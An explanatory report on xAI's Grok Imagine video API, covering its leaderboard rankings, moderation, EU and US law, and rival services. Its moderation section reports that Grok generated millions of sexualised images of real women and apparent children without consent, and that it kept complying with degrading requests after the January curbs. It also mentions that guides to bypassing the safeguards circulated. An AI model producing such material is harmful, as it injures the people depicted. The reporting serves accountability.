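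The January model ranked lower when people could hear its sound. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* placed it 11th, at 1,078 points, while it ranked fourth without sound. Veo 3.1 was fourth with sound, at 1,094, and Sora 2 Pro was 13th, at 1,072. New competitors had appeared by then, so these ranks do not show where the model would have stood with sound in January, but they suggest that its picture was stronger than its soundtrack.

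It is also unclear who cast the votes behind the January result. Artificial Analysis was inviting visitors to vote on its site at the time. But under rules it published later, public votes count towards its silent image-to-video ratings only if they were cast before 1 January 2026, and its current method excludes public votes from every video ranking.

xAI had real first places behind its claim to state-of-the-art quality. Besides leading in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis, the model was first in image-to-video on both sites, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. But in text-to-video, the task xAI chose for its table, LMArena's voters put it fourth, and its first place on Artificial Analysis was probably for silent clips. xAI's more modest statement, that the model was "on par with today's top providers", has better support because it fits the results from both arenas.

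### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which clip someone preferred, even if neither followed the prompt. The Markup's *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (2026) describes a test, run with the news organisation CalMatters, of four commercial video models on nine styles of dance. The models produced 36 clips of lifelike dancers, but none of the dancers performed the dance in the prompt. An arena voter could still have chosen a favourite from any pair, which would have raised the winner's rating.

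Ratings also don't show how consistent a model is. Suppose one model always makes an acceptable clip, while another makes a superb clip half the time and an unusable one the other half. Each would win half of the contests between them, so the formula would give them equal ratings. But an online shop that ordered one clip for each of ten thousand products from the second model would get about five thousand unusable clips.

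Voters see only short clips. The January model can generate 15 seconds of video, but voters in both arenas would probably miss a character's face starting to change after 12 seconds. The arenas also do not test whether a character keeps the same voice when a developer extends a scene or joins several clips.

Commercial customers often need their products shown with an accuracy that evaluators unfamiliar with those products cannot judge. Artificial Analysis includes product shots among its prompts, and for image-to-video it displays the starting picture for evaluators to compare with the result. But if that picture shows only the front of a shoe, they cannot tell whether the video shows the correct heel.

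In its editing rankings, Artificial Analysis scores a model that refuses some jobs only on the ones it completes, and adds a note saying so. A highly ranked model could therefore be unusable for a business whose footage includes real people, if it refuses to edit that footage.

### Criticism of the arenas

The best-known criticism came in April 2025 from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers at Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. Willison (2025) recounts its objection in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, which was that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a chatbot and publish only the best score. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

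Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a margin of error of 12 points, the highest score will on average be about nine points too high through luck alone. That equals the gap between Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 in text-to-video.

Arena defends private testing in its *FAQ*, arguing that AI developers try out many versions out of public view anyway, and that its site gives the public a say in which ones they release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every provider may test multiple versions. Arena labels a score from private testing "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes.

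Richer companies have an advantage even when every company has the same permission, because they can afford to build more versions. Requiring new votes is a better safeguard, since a score that is high by luck is unlikely to stay high after thousands more comparisons.

The criticism applies to video. LMArena told users in January 2026 that they might come across unreleased video models under codenames. xAI's model already had 7,147 text-to-video votes in the ranking from the day before the API opened, so people had evidently been judging it before outside developers could use it. The ranking does not show whether xAI also tested other versions.

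The model's score stayed at 1,357 between January and May while the number of votes rose to 108,058, which suggests that luck did not inflate the score.

Companies can also learn what voters like through private testing. Arena shares data from tests of unreleased models with their developers, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research suggesting that a high ranking may partly reflect a model's adaptation to the platform. For example, a video company could tune its model to make the first few seconds striking. Artificial Analysis is probably less vulnerable to such tuning because it chooses the prompts and evaluators, but a company could still tune a model for its standard ten-second clip.

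Another concern is that people could vote on clips made from someone else's prompt until Arena moved its video contests from the chat service Discord to its own website. Arena began including votes from the website on 21 January 2026, a week before xAI's launch, and by 10 March only the person who wrote the prompt could vote. That person knows best what the prompt meant, so later votes should be a better guide to whether a model followed it.

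Both operators also have commercial interests. Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks and has reported annualised revenue of $100 million. Artificial Analysis says it accepts no payment for listing a model or for a favourable result. DeepLearning.AI's article on Grok Imagine disclosed that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. None of this is evidence that anyone altered a score. Arena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

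### The rankings through 2026

In Arena's text-to-video ranking, the January model lost places without losing points:

| Date | Rank | Score | Rank spread | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 4th | 1,357 ± 12 | 1 to 7 | 1,370 |
| 6 March | 6th | 1,358 ± 9 | 1 to 10 | 1,381 |
| 12 May | 8th | 1,357 ± 7 | 3 to 11 | 1,457 |

By Arena's March ranking, two more Google models, probably the 1080p versions of Veo 3.1 that Arena had added in February, had overtaken the January model. In Arena's May ranking, new models from ByteDance and Alibaba led. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies them as Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0, whose scores were still preliminary when the article appeared. The May leader was 100 points ahead of the January model, which implies that voters would prefer the leader's clip 64% of the time.

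The January model held first place for longer in image-to-video. Arena still ranked it first on 6 March, with 1,404 points against 1,402 for a Google model. Seedance 2.0 took the lead in the spring, but xAI reportedly regained it in June with Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview, which had 1,473 points.

That lead did not last:

| Image-to-video ranking | January model | Version 1.5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
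| Artificial Analysis, with sound, August | 11th (1,076) | 4th (1,110) | Seedance 2.0 (1,192) |
| Artificial Analysis, silent, August | 5th (1,325) | 4th (1,328) | Gemini Omni Flash (1,365) |
| Artificial Analysis, with sound, October | Not listed | 9th (1,067) | MiniMax H3 (1,140) |
| Arena, 1 December | 15th (1,410) | 11th (1,453) | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (1,510) |

In August, version 1.5 led the January model by 34 points on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, enough to win about 55% of direct contests. Without sound, its lead was a negligible three points. xAI had promised better movement as well as clearer speech, but these voters seem to have noticed mainly the sound.

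Version 1.5's score fell from 1,110 in August to 1,067 in October, but Artificial Analysis had changed the model it uses as the fixed point of its scale, so the drop does not show that the clips got worse. Version 1.5's lead over Kling 3.0 Pro at 1080p grew from 39 points in August to 67 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* in October. Higher resolution may be one reason, since the prices listed beside the scores match xAI's rates for 720p in August and 1080p in October. Version 1.5 still dropped from fourth to ninth, partly because of strong new models such as FLUX 3 Max and Wan 3.0.

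By December, Arena's voters would be expected to prefer the leading Gemini model to version 1.5 in 58% of contests. But Arena tested version 1.5 at 720p, so its score does not reflect the 1080p output that developers can now buy.

xAI also has a newer entry in Arena's text-to-video ranking, grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent, which Arena added on 5 September. If it works like the Grok Imagine Agent in xAI's apps, which joins several clips, its score would not tell developers what to expect from a single request to version 1.5.

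In video editing, the January model fell from first place in March to fourth of seven by the end of June, according to the website Agentpedia. It had 1,264 points on Arena, against 1,377 for Seedance 2.0, 1,251 for Kling o3 Pro and 1,194 for Runway's Aleph. With a 70-point lead, it should be preferred to Aleph 60% of the time, close to the 64% that xAI reported from its own test.

On 1 December, Arena still included the January model among five image-to-video models with the best scores for their cost, counting only models with enough price data. Version 1.5 was not among them because Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash scored higher and cost less per clip.

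## Moderation, consent and the law

When xAI opened its video API on 28 January 2026, regulators in several countries were already investigating Grok over still images. For weeks, people had been asking Grok's account on X to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok had posted the results publicly. These requests did not go through the API.

### The images on X

The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traced the rush of requests to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

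The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled to all 4.6 million images, that is about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

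Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about 30,000. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so its interval is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's estimate depends more on its definition of "sexualized" than on its sampling. It counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so the total combines altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. An AI tool sorted the images, although a CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

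The three million figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual images, and the 23,000 figure is not a count of images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The opinion article *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the finding when it refers to "at least 23,000" such images.

Other counts still suggest that Grok was producing these pictures on a huge scale. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images, checked some by hand and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. AI Forensics reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

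X was slow to remove even the worst material. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Engadget reported that some pictures remained available at their direct web addresses after X took down the posts.

### The January restrictions

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, which reduced the number of images.

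On 14 January, X announced a further limit: Grok's X account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. X also said that Grok would block the generation of such pictures where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app or website.

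Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and invented scenarios in which the person pictured had not consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that Grok often complied. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the figures from the same investigation.

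Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told it the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the purpose was to degrade the person. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced images for 29 of 43 requests, so the problem persisted on the day xAI launched the video API. The share of requests that produced images fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance.

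Reuters reporters sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama requests identical or nearly identical to those they sent Grok, and all three refused every request. This is the most damaging finding for xAI because it shows that other companies had already built safeguards that could handle these requests. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so its test does not show how Grok would have handled such requests.

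X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times or address Reuters' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". TechSpot reported that X had earlier said it would treat people who ask Grok for illegal material the same as people who upload it. That policy punishes users afterwards, but critics objected to Grok making the pictures at all.

### Evidence about video

All of these findings concern still images. The main evidence about video comes from WIRED's June article, *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026). WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links on Grok.com and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), the subjects included celebrities and an elected American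 politician, and guides to bypassing the safeguards were circulating openly.

WIRED's finding does not show how common such clips are, because most Grok Imagine creations are private by default and the public links are not a random sample. The links also had no creation dates, so some of the clips may have predated the January restrictions. But xAI was still hosting them five months after promising to do better.

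Neither Reuters nor WIRED tested the API. Grok's apps and the API may use different filters, so a developer can't assume that the API has the same weaknesses, or that xAI has fixed them there.

### What an API developer sees

Moderation can end a video job with an `invalid_argument` error or, if the clip is already finished, with a `respect_moderation` value of `false`.

The moderation field is only a yes or a no. The reply format in xAI's video guide includes no category or score, and the sample code just prints "Video filtered by moderation", so a developer cannot tell whether the problem was in the picture, the movement or the soundtrack.

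Suppose the online shop sells swimwear and wants a clip of the woman in a catalogue photograph walking along a beach. If the filter blocks the clip, the shop can change the prompt, crop the photograph or try again unchanged, but it has no information to help it choose. Each attempt may also cost money, since at least one reseller charges for clips that are blocked after generation.

Customers who use xAI's text models have more control over moderation. In October, SpaceXSI introduced moderation settings for sexual content, violence and profanity, but only for text requests. A publisher of children's stories can therefore ask for cleaner text but must screen the accompanying videos itself.

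xAI's acceptable use policy, a separate document from the developer guides, already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children in 2025. The scandal was thus a failure to enforce rules that xAI had written down.

A filter also cannot detect whether the person in a photograph has consented. xAI recommends reference pictures for virtual try-ons, in which an app changes the clothes in a photograph of a real person. Someone who digitally undresses a colleague uses much the same process. A request from a customer who uploads her own photograph to try on a bikini may look identical to one from a stranger who copied that photograph from her social media page. The Reuters tests were easier cases for a filter because the prompts included an explicit statement that the person had not consented.

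The shop is better placed than xAI to check. It can require customers to log in, ask them to confirm whose photograph they are uploading, and record the answer.

### Too weak and too strict

Users of Grok Imagine have also complained that later versions block legitimate work. This is compatible with the criticism that the safeguards are too weak. Abusive requests are usually a small share of the total, so a filter can easily block many legitimate requests and still miss abusive ones.

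Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are abusive. A filter catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 abusive requests | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 legitimate requests | 1,998 | 97,902 |

More than 95% of the people whose requests the filter blocks have done nothing wrong, yet five abusive clips still get through. A stricter filter would catch some of those five but also block more legitimate work. xAI's video guide doesn't give rates for either kind of error, so outsiders can't tell how the company balances them.

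Repeated attempts make the weakness worse. If each abusive attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one clip through. A provider can reduce this risk by detecting repeated attempts instead of judging each request separately, but it has to know which requests come from the same person.

### When an app stands between xAI and the user

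Many people who use the video model have no account with xAI. They may use an app whose developer buys access from a reseller, which sends the requests to xAI with its own API key. If one of the app's customers makes an abusive request, xAI may see only the reseller's key.

xAI began to address this problem for text in September 2026. Developers can now add a `safety_identifier`, a code that identifies an end user without revealing their name. SpaceXSI says this lets the company attribute a violation to that user rather than to the developer's key.

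SpaceXSI lists the field for its chat and Responses endpoints and for the Batch API, but not for ordinary video requests. The Batch API also accepts video jobs, so the field may work for them, although this isn't in the release notes. Developers have no documented way to tell xAI which customer was responsible for an ordinary video request.

xAI can block an app's key, so if one customer repeatedly breaks the rules, all the others could lose the service too. A developer should therefore save each job number with the customer's account number, limit how often one person can retry after a block, and be ready to identify and suspend an offender.

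### Likenesses, watermarks and stored files

xAI's video guide has no rules on real people's likenesses or on copyright, either in the pictures customers supply or in the finished clips. The API accepts photographs of people, and one of xAI's own examples starts from two portraits.

The company is stricter about voices and accepts recordings for a video only from trusted partners. But this limit applies only to the video service. SpaceXSI has offered voice cloning from a short audio clip in its speech APIs since May.

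The guide does not mention watermarks or provenance data, which records how a file was made. The clips may still be marked, because a provider can mark every file automatically without giving customers a setting for it.

Providers commonly mark videos by attaching provenance data to the file or by hiding a watermark in the picture. A watermark is harder to remove but needs a matching detector. Attached data is easy to read but also easy to lose when software trims or converts the video, so people who make longer films with the API could accidentally strip it out when they cut and join clips.

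The video guide does not say how long xAI keeps its own copy of a clip after the temporary link expires. Customers have more control over clips they save in xAI's storage. If someone complains about a saved clip, the developer should remove the post, revoke any public link and delete the stored file. Otherwise, the clip could remain available at its direct address, as happened with images on X.

### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

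Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate material of real people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they offer their systems there, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

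The ban covers video and sound as well as pictures. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the conditions for providers, the companies that offer the systems, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

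Only the second condition is likely to matter for a general video generator such as Grok Imagine. After January, xAI could hardly argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, so a case would probably depend on the company's safeguards.

The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, explains how to judge providers' preventive measures. These can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers also have to respond when people find ways around them. Because the test refers to the state of the art, a competitor's better filter could count as evidence that xAI's measures are inadequate.

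For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, which makes it narrower than the public debate about Grok. Most pictures of women in bikinis fall outside it, so Grok could fail the Reuters test again without breaking this rule. The regulation also allows for legitimate products, such as try-on and medical applications. The ban therefore shouldn't affect a swimwear shop whose clips expose nothing intimate.

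A company that builds its own app on the API and offers it in the EU should expect to need safeguards too, since it is putting an AI system on the market. The Act calls a business that only uses such a system a deployer, and a deployer breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited material. The definition of a deployer excludes private use, so an individual who makes a sexual deepfake at home would be dealt with under criminal law instead.

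Enforcement is also divided between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises AI systems built into very large platforms such as X, and national authorities, which supervise most other companies that use AI. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

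### Marking and labelling in the EU

The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated video in a form that software can detect. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

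The January model and version 1.5 came out before August, so they qualified for the extra time. The cheaper 1.5-lite may not have qualified, because xAI's documentation still marked it as new in November. If xAI released it after 2 August, its clips had to be marked from the first day. The rule now covers new clips from all three models.

The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the customer's material are exempt. Brightening a clip would probably qualify, but most of the edits xAI advertises, such as removing a car or turning summer into winter, would not, because they change what the video shows.

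The business that uses the system has a separate duty to label deepfakes. A marketing agency that makes a realistic clip of a politician has to tell viewers that the clip is artificial, even if xAI has already put an invisible mark in the file. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the extension to December did not apply to these labels.

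The maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000.

### The Take It Down Act

The main federal law in the United States is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. It also requires certain platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

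The duty applies mostly to public websites and apps whose main purpose is to host what users post, such as X. An API that returns a file to a paying developer does not fit that description well, so in most cases the duty will fall on the site where someone publishes the clip. An app built on the API could be covered if it is mainly a public gallery of its users' videos. Grok.com is harder to classify because it is mainly a tool for making things but also hosts public links.

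Like the EU ban, the Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct. It would not cover most of the swimwear pictures from January, although state laws may go further. It also does not specify how AI companies must build their filters. The EU rules require much more of an API provider.

### Investigations and lawsuits

The official investigations have focused on X and the Grok chatbot. The table gives the latest known step in each.

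| Authority | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X's handling of risks from Grok | Opened on 26 January 2026, undecided in early December |
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | X's duties to protect users | Opened in January 2026, with an update on 14 October |
| US state attorneys general | xAI's measures against non-consensual images | Questions from 35 states and a cease-and-desist letter from California, by early February |

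The Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had published. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X might argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either part of X or closely enough related to belong in the reports.

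That omission could now have consequences under the AI Act too. The regulation that added the deepfake ban makes a very large platform's own risk assessment the starting point for checking any AI system built into it. If X leaves Grok out of its assessment, regulators lack that starting point. The API is not a very large platform, so a decision against X would not settle whether xAI's video service complies with the law.

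In Britain, Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom's October update (2026) covered two separate matters, the Grok investigation and X's first quarterly report on hate and terror content. The warning reported in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) was about the hate and terror content and was not a ruling on Grok.

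The American figures come from *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*, an article about the Reuters investigation. France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were also investigating in January, according to TechSpot. Several countries banned Grok altogether, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

Private lawsuits accuse xAI of more than regulators have. Vergnolle cites one accusation that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and another that the company failed to install "industry-standard guardrails". Both are allegations, not court findings. Vergnolle also links to a March Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

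SpaceX inherited these disputes when it bought xAI. In its stock-market filing, it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

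## The rivals and the future of the service

Eight months after xAI's launch, only one of the four rival models in its comparison table, Veo 3.1 Fast, was still available through its maker's API. Google withdrew Veo 3 from its Gemini API in June 2026, and OpenAI withdrew Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro in September. In November, SpaceX reportedly laid off most of the people who worked on Grok Imagine.

### What developers could buy in January

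OpenAI opened its video API on 6 October 2025 with Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI, *Changelog*). Google released Veo 3.1 to developers on 15 October (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025, *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*).

| January 2026 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 4, 8 or 12 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 4K | 720p, or 1792 × 1024 on Pro | 720p |
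| Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference pictures | Up to 3 | No | No |
| Changing a finished clip | Extension | Remixing | Editing by instruction |
| Direct access | Gemini API, Vertex AI | OpenAI API | xAI API |

Grok Imagine offered the most flexible clip lengths. A developer who needed a ten-second clip could order one, whereas with Sora they had to buy twelve seconds and trim it. Veo offered the highest resolution. Google had added 4K output on 13 January, two weeks before xAI launched Grok Imagine, which was limited to 720p.

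Google also let developers set a new clip's first and last frames, or extend the clip repeatedly until it lasted a minute or more. Each extension continued from the final second of the previous clip, which matches Ethan He's recollection of how Veo 3 worked. At launch, xAI's API didn't let developers extend clips or set the last frame.

xAI was ahead in editing. Sora's remix command made a new version of an earlier clip, which OpenAI identified by its job number, so it was of no use for footage from a camera. OpenAI added an endpoint for editing existing videos only in March. Google's announcement of Veo 3.1 included no command for changing footage by instruction. This may be why xAI tested its editing against Kling o1 and Runway's Aleph instead of the two rivals in its main table.

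Google's cloud documentation lists audio as "not supported" for Veo 3.1, which could mislead developers comparing the services, because the model does generate dialogue and sound effects. The entry is in a list of file types, so it presumably means that customers cannot supply or receive a separate audio file.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 12 March 2026, OpenAI added 20-second clips, 1080p output on Sora 2 Pro, extensions, reusable characters, batch jobs and the editing endpoint to Sora. It told developers that editing would replace remixing, which it planned to deprecate in six months. On 24 March, it announced that it would discontinue the whole product.

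OpenAI told Engadget that it was shutting down Sora because of a narrower focus and growing demand for computing power (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). It said the Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the physical world, to help robots carry out real tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work.

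These accounts are consistent. Sora occupied processors that OpenAI could use for products that earned more, and even a good, popular video model can lose its processors to such products. OpenAI could have made its decision without considering how Sora ranked against Veo or Grok Imagine.

Sora's website and app closed on 26 April and its API on 24 September, according to the schedule in OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. App users could export their videos, but OpenAI warned that it would permanently delete their Sora data after the closure and any final export period.

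OpenAI may return to video. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported such a plan later in the year, and described the original closure as part of wider cuts to server-intensive "side projects". A new Sora might not help the old one's customers, since OpenAI could give it a different API.

### Google moves to Gemini Omni

Google still sells Veo 3.1, but its newer video models belong to the Gemini Omni family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* lists Omni alongside Gemini among the company's main models and Veo among its specialised ones.

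Developers edit with Omni through conversation. They ask for a change, look at the result and then ask for another, as they would with a human editor. The model has developed quickly:

| Release in 2026 | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Omni Flash preview, 30 June | Clips of 3 to 10 seconds at 720p, from text or a picture, with editing |
| Omni 1.1 Flash, 27 August | Extension, first and last frames, and 1080p or 4K by enlargement |
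| Omni 1.2 Flash, 5 November | Clips of up to 15 seconds, up to 6 reference pictures, longer extended videos |

*Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announces the latest version of Google's model and a 30% price cut, which brings it to roughly the price of the January model. Its speech should also sound more natural, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). People who don't write software can try some of its functions for free in Google's Flow and Vids apps, but need an expensive AI Ultra subscription to use it in the Gemini app.

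With version 1.2, Google caught up with Grok Imagine on clip length and overtook it on editing. Omni can edit 15 seconds of video, while xAI's editing endpoint is limited to 8.7 seconds. Developers can extend an Omni clip to a total of 30 seconds, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's log. With Grok Imagine, they can reach 25 seconds before they have to cut and join files. Omni does all of this with one model, while xAI splits these functions between version 1.5 and the January model.

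xAI keeps an advantage in reference pictures, of which version 1.5 accepts 14. It also produces 1080p directly from text or a starting picture, whereas Google introduced Omni's 1080p as enlarged video.

Google has also moved into interactive video. Genie 4, released on 19 November, streams a generated world with sound while the user steers through it with a keyboard. Ethan He's team at xAI researched interactive video, but xAI has not added it to its video API.

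### Seedance and Kling

OpenAI's exit left more of the market to the specialist companies, including two from China that xAI had omitted from its launch table. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had its biggest success in the spring, when Seedance 2.0 overtook the American models to lead public rankings. Its successor, Seedance 2.5, edits much longer footage than Grok Imagine, and developers outside China can buy it through Vercel.

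Kuaishou has updated Kling at a similar pace. When xAI launched its API, developers could buy Kling 2.5 Turbo for generation and Kling o1 for editing, and Kuaishou had released successors to both by the summer. Kling led in the VEFX-Bench editing test, which made it a closer rival to Grok Imagine than Veo or Sora for customers who mainly need to change existing footage.

Kuaishou also sells Kling through its own developer API. In June, the website The AI Map listed Kling, Runway, Luma, Pika and Veo 3.1 as active alternatives in its guide for developers leaving Sora. The guide also noted that Stability AI had already discontinued its hosted video API, so OpenAI was not the only company to leave.

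### Buying through another company

Developers can buy access to Grok Imagine from xAI or through an intermediary. Of xAI's five launch partners, Fal sells API access to models from many companies, ComfyUI and Flora give designers a visual workspace for connecting one generation step to the next, and Invideo and HeyGen make video apps for people who don't write code. Vercel and Cloudflare later added Grok Imagine to their gateways, which pass developers' requests on to many AI companies.

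The main benefit of a gateway is convenience. A developer who wants to compare Grok Imagine with Veo and Kling would otherwise need three accounts, three keys and three sets of code. A gateway requires only one account, and much of the code stays the same when the developer changes models. Vercel can also route a request for Veo 3.1 to more than one provider, so the request can still succeed if one provider fails.

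In return, a developer who uses a reseller depends on two companies instead of one. A request may wait in the reseller's queue before it reaches xAI's. If xAI adds a setting, customers may have to wait until the reseller supports it. Vercel's customers also accept the terms of whichever provider handles their request, so using a gateway doesn't exempt them from the model maker's rules.

A reseller can also drop a model before its maker does. In *Is the Sora API available through third party platforms until September?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer wrote that Microsoft's Azure planned to end support for Sora 2 on 6 June, more than three months before OpenAI's own date. The customer's team had planned around the later date. A forum post is weak evidence of Microsoft's schedule, but customers who use a reseller do need to plan around the reseller's date.

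A gateway cannot keep a model available once xAI has withdrawn it everywhere, because routing requires another provider that runs the same model. It can still help by making it easier to move to a different model. A developer who uses only Grok Imagine and never expects to switch has less reason to accept the extra dependency.

### Who maintains Grok Imagine

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that on 11 February, days after two of xAI's co-founders left, Musk told staff that Imagine would be one of the company's four main areas, alongside Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, and Macrohard, a software company run by AI agents.

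Musk treated Sora's closure as an opportunity. The day after OpenAI's announcement, he wrote on social media that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic" and that "We are doubling down", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). xAI released version 1.5 that summer.

By August, however, Musk was focused on coding. On 15 August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Around then, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to five anonymous insiders cited in an article in The Information, which Pearl (2026) summarises in *Not 'Used to Losing'*. That month, the company also released Grok Bot, a set of AI agents that do work on a computer in the cloud.

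In November, The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine had lost their jobs in the previous week. They belonged to the SpaceX Super Intelligence group, which explains the name SpaceXSI in the developer documentation. The article said the cuts removed most of the team, which would mean it had fewer than about 120 members beforehand.

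Two Chinese news services relayed further details on 13 November. TMTPost (钛媒体) wrote in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* that a few employees had stayed to keep the product running and that the company was concentrating on coding tools and Grok Bot. Jiemian (界面), a business news service, added in *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026) that the tool remained open to users but had an uncertain future without a dedicated development team.

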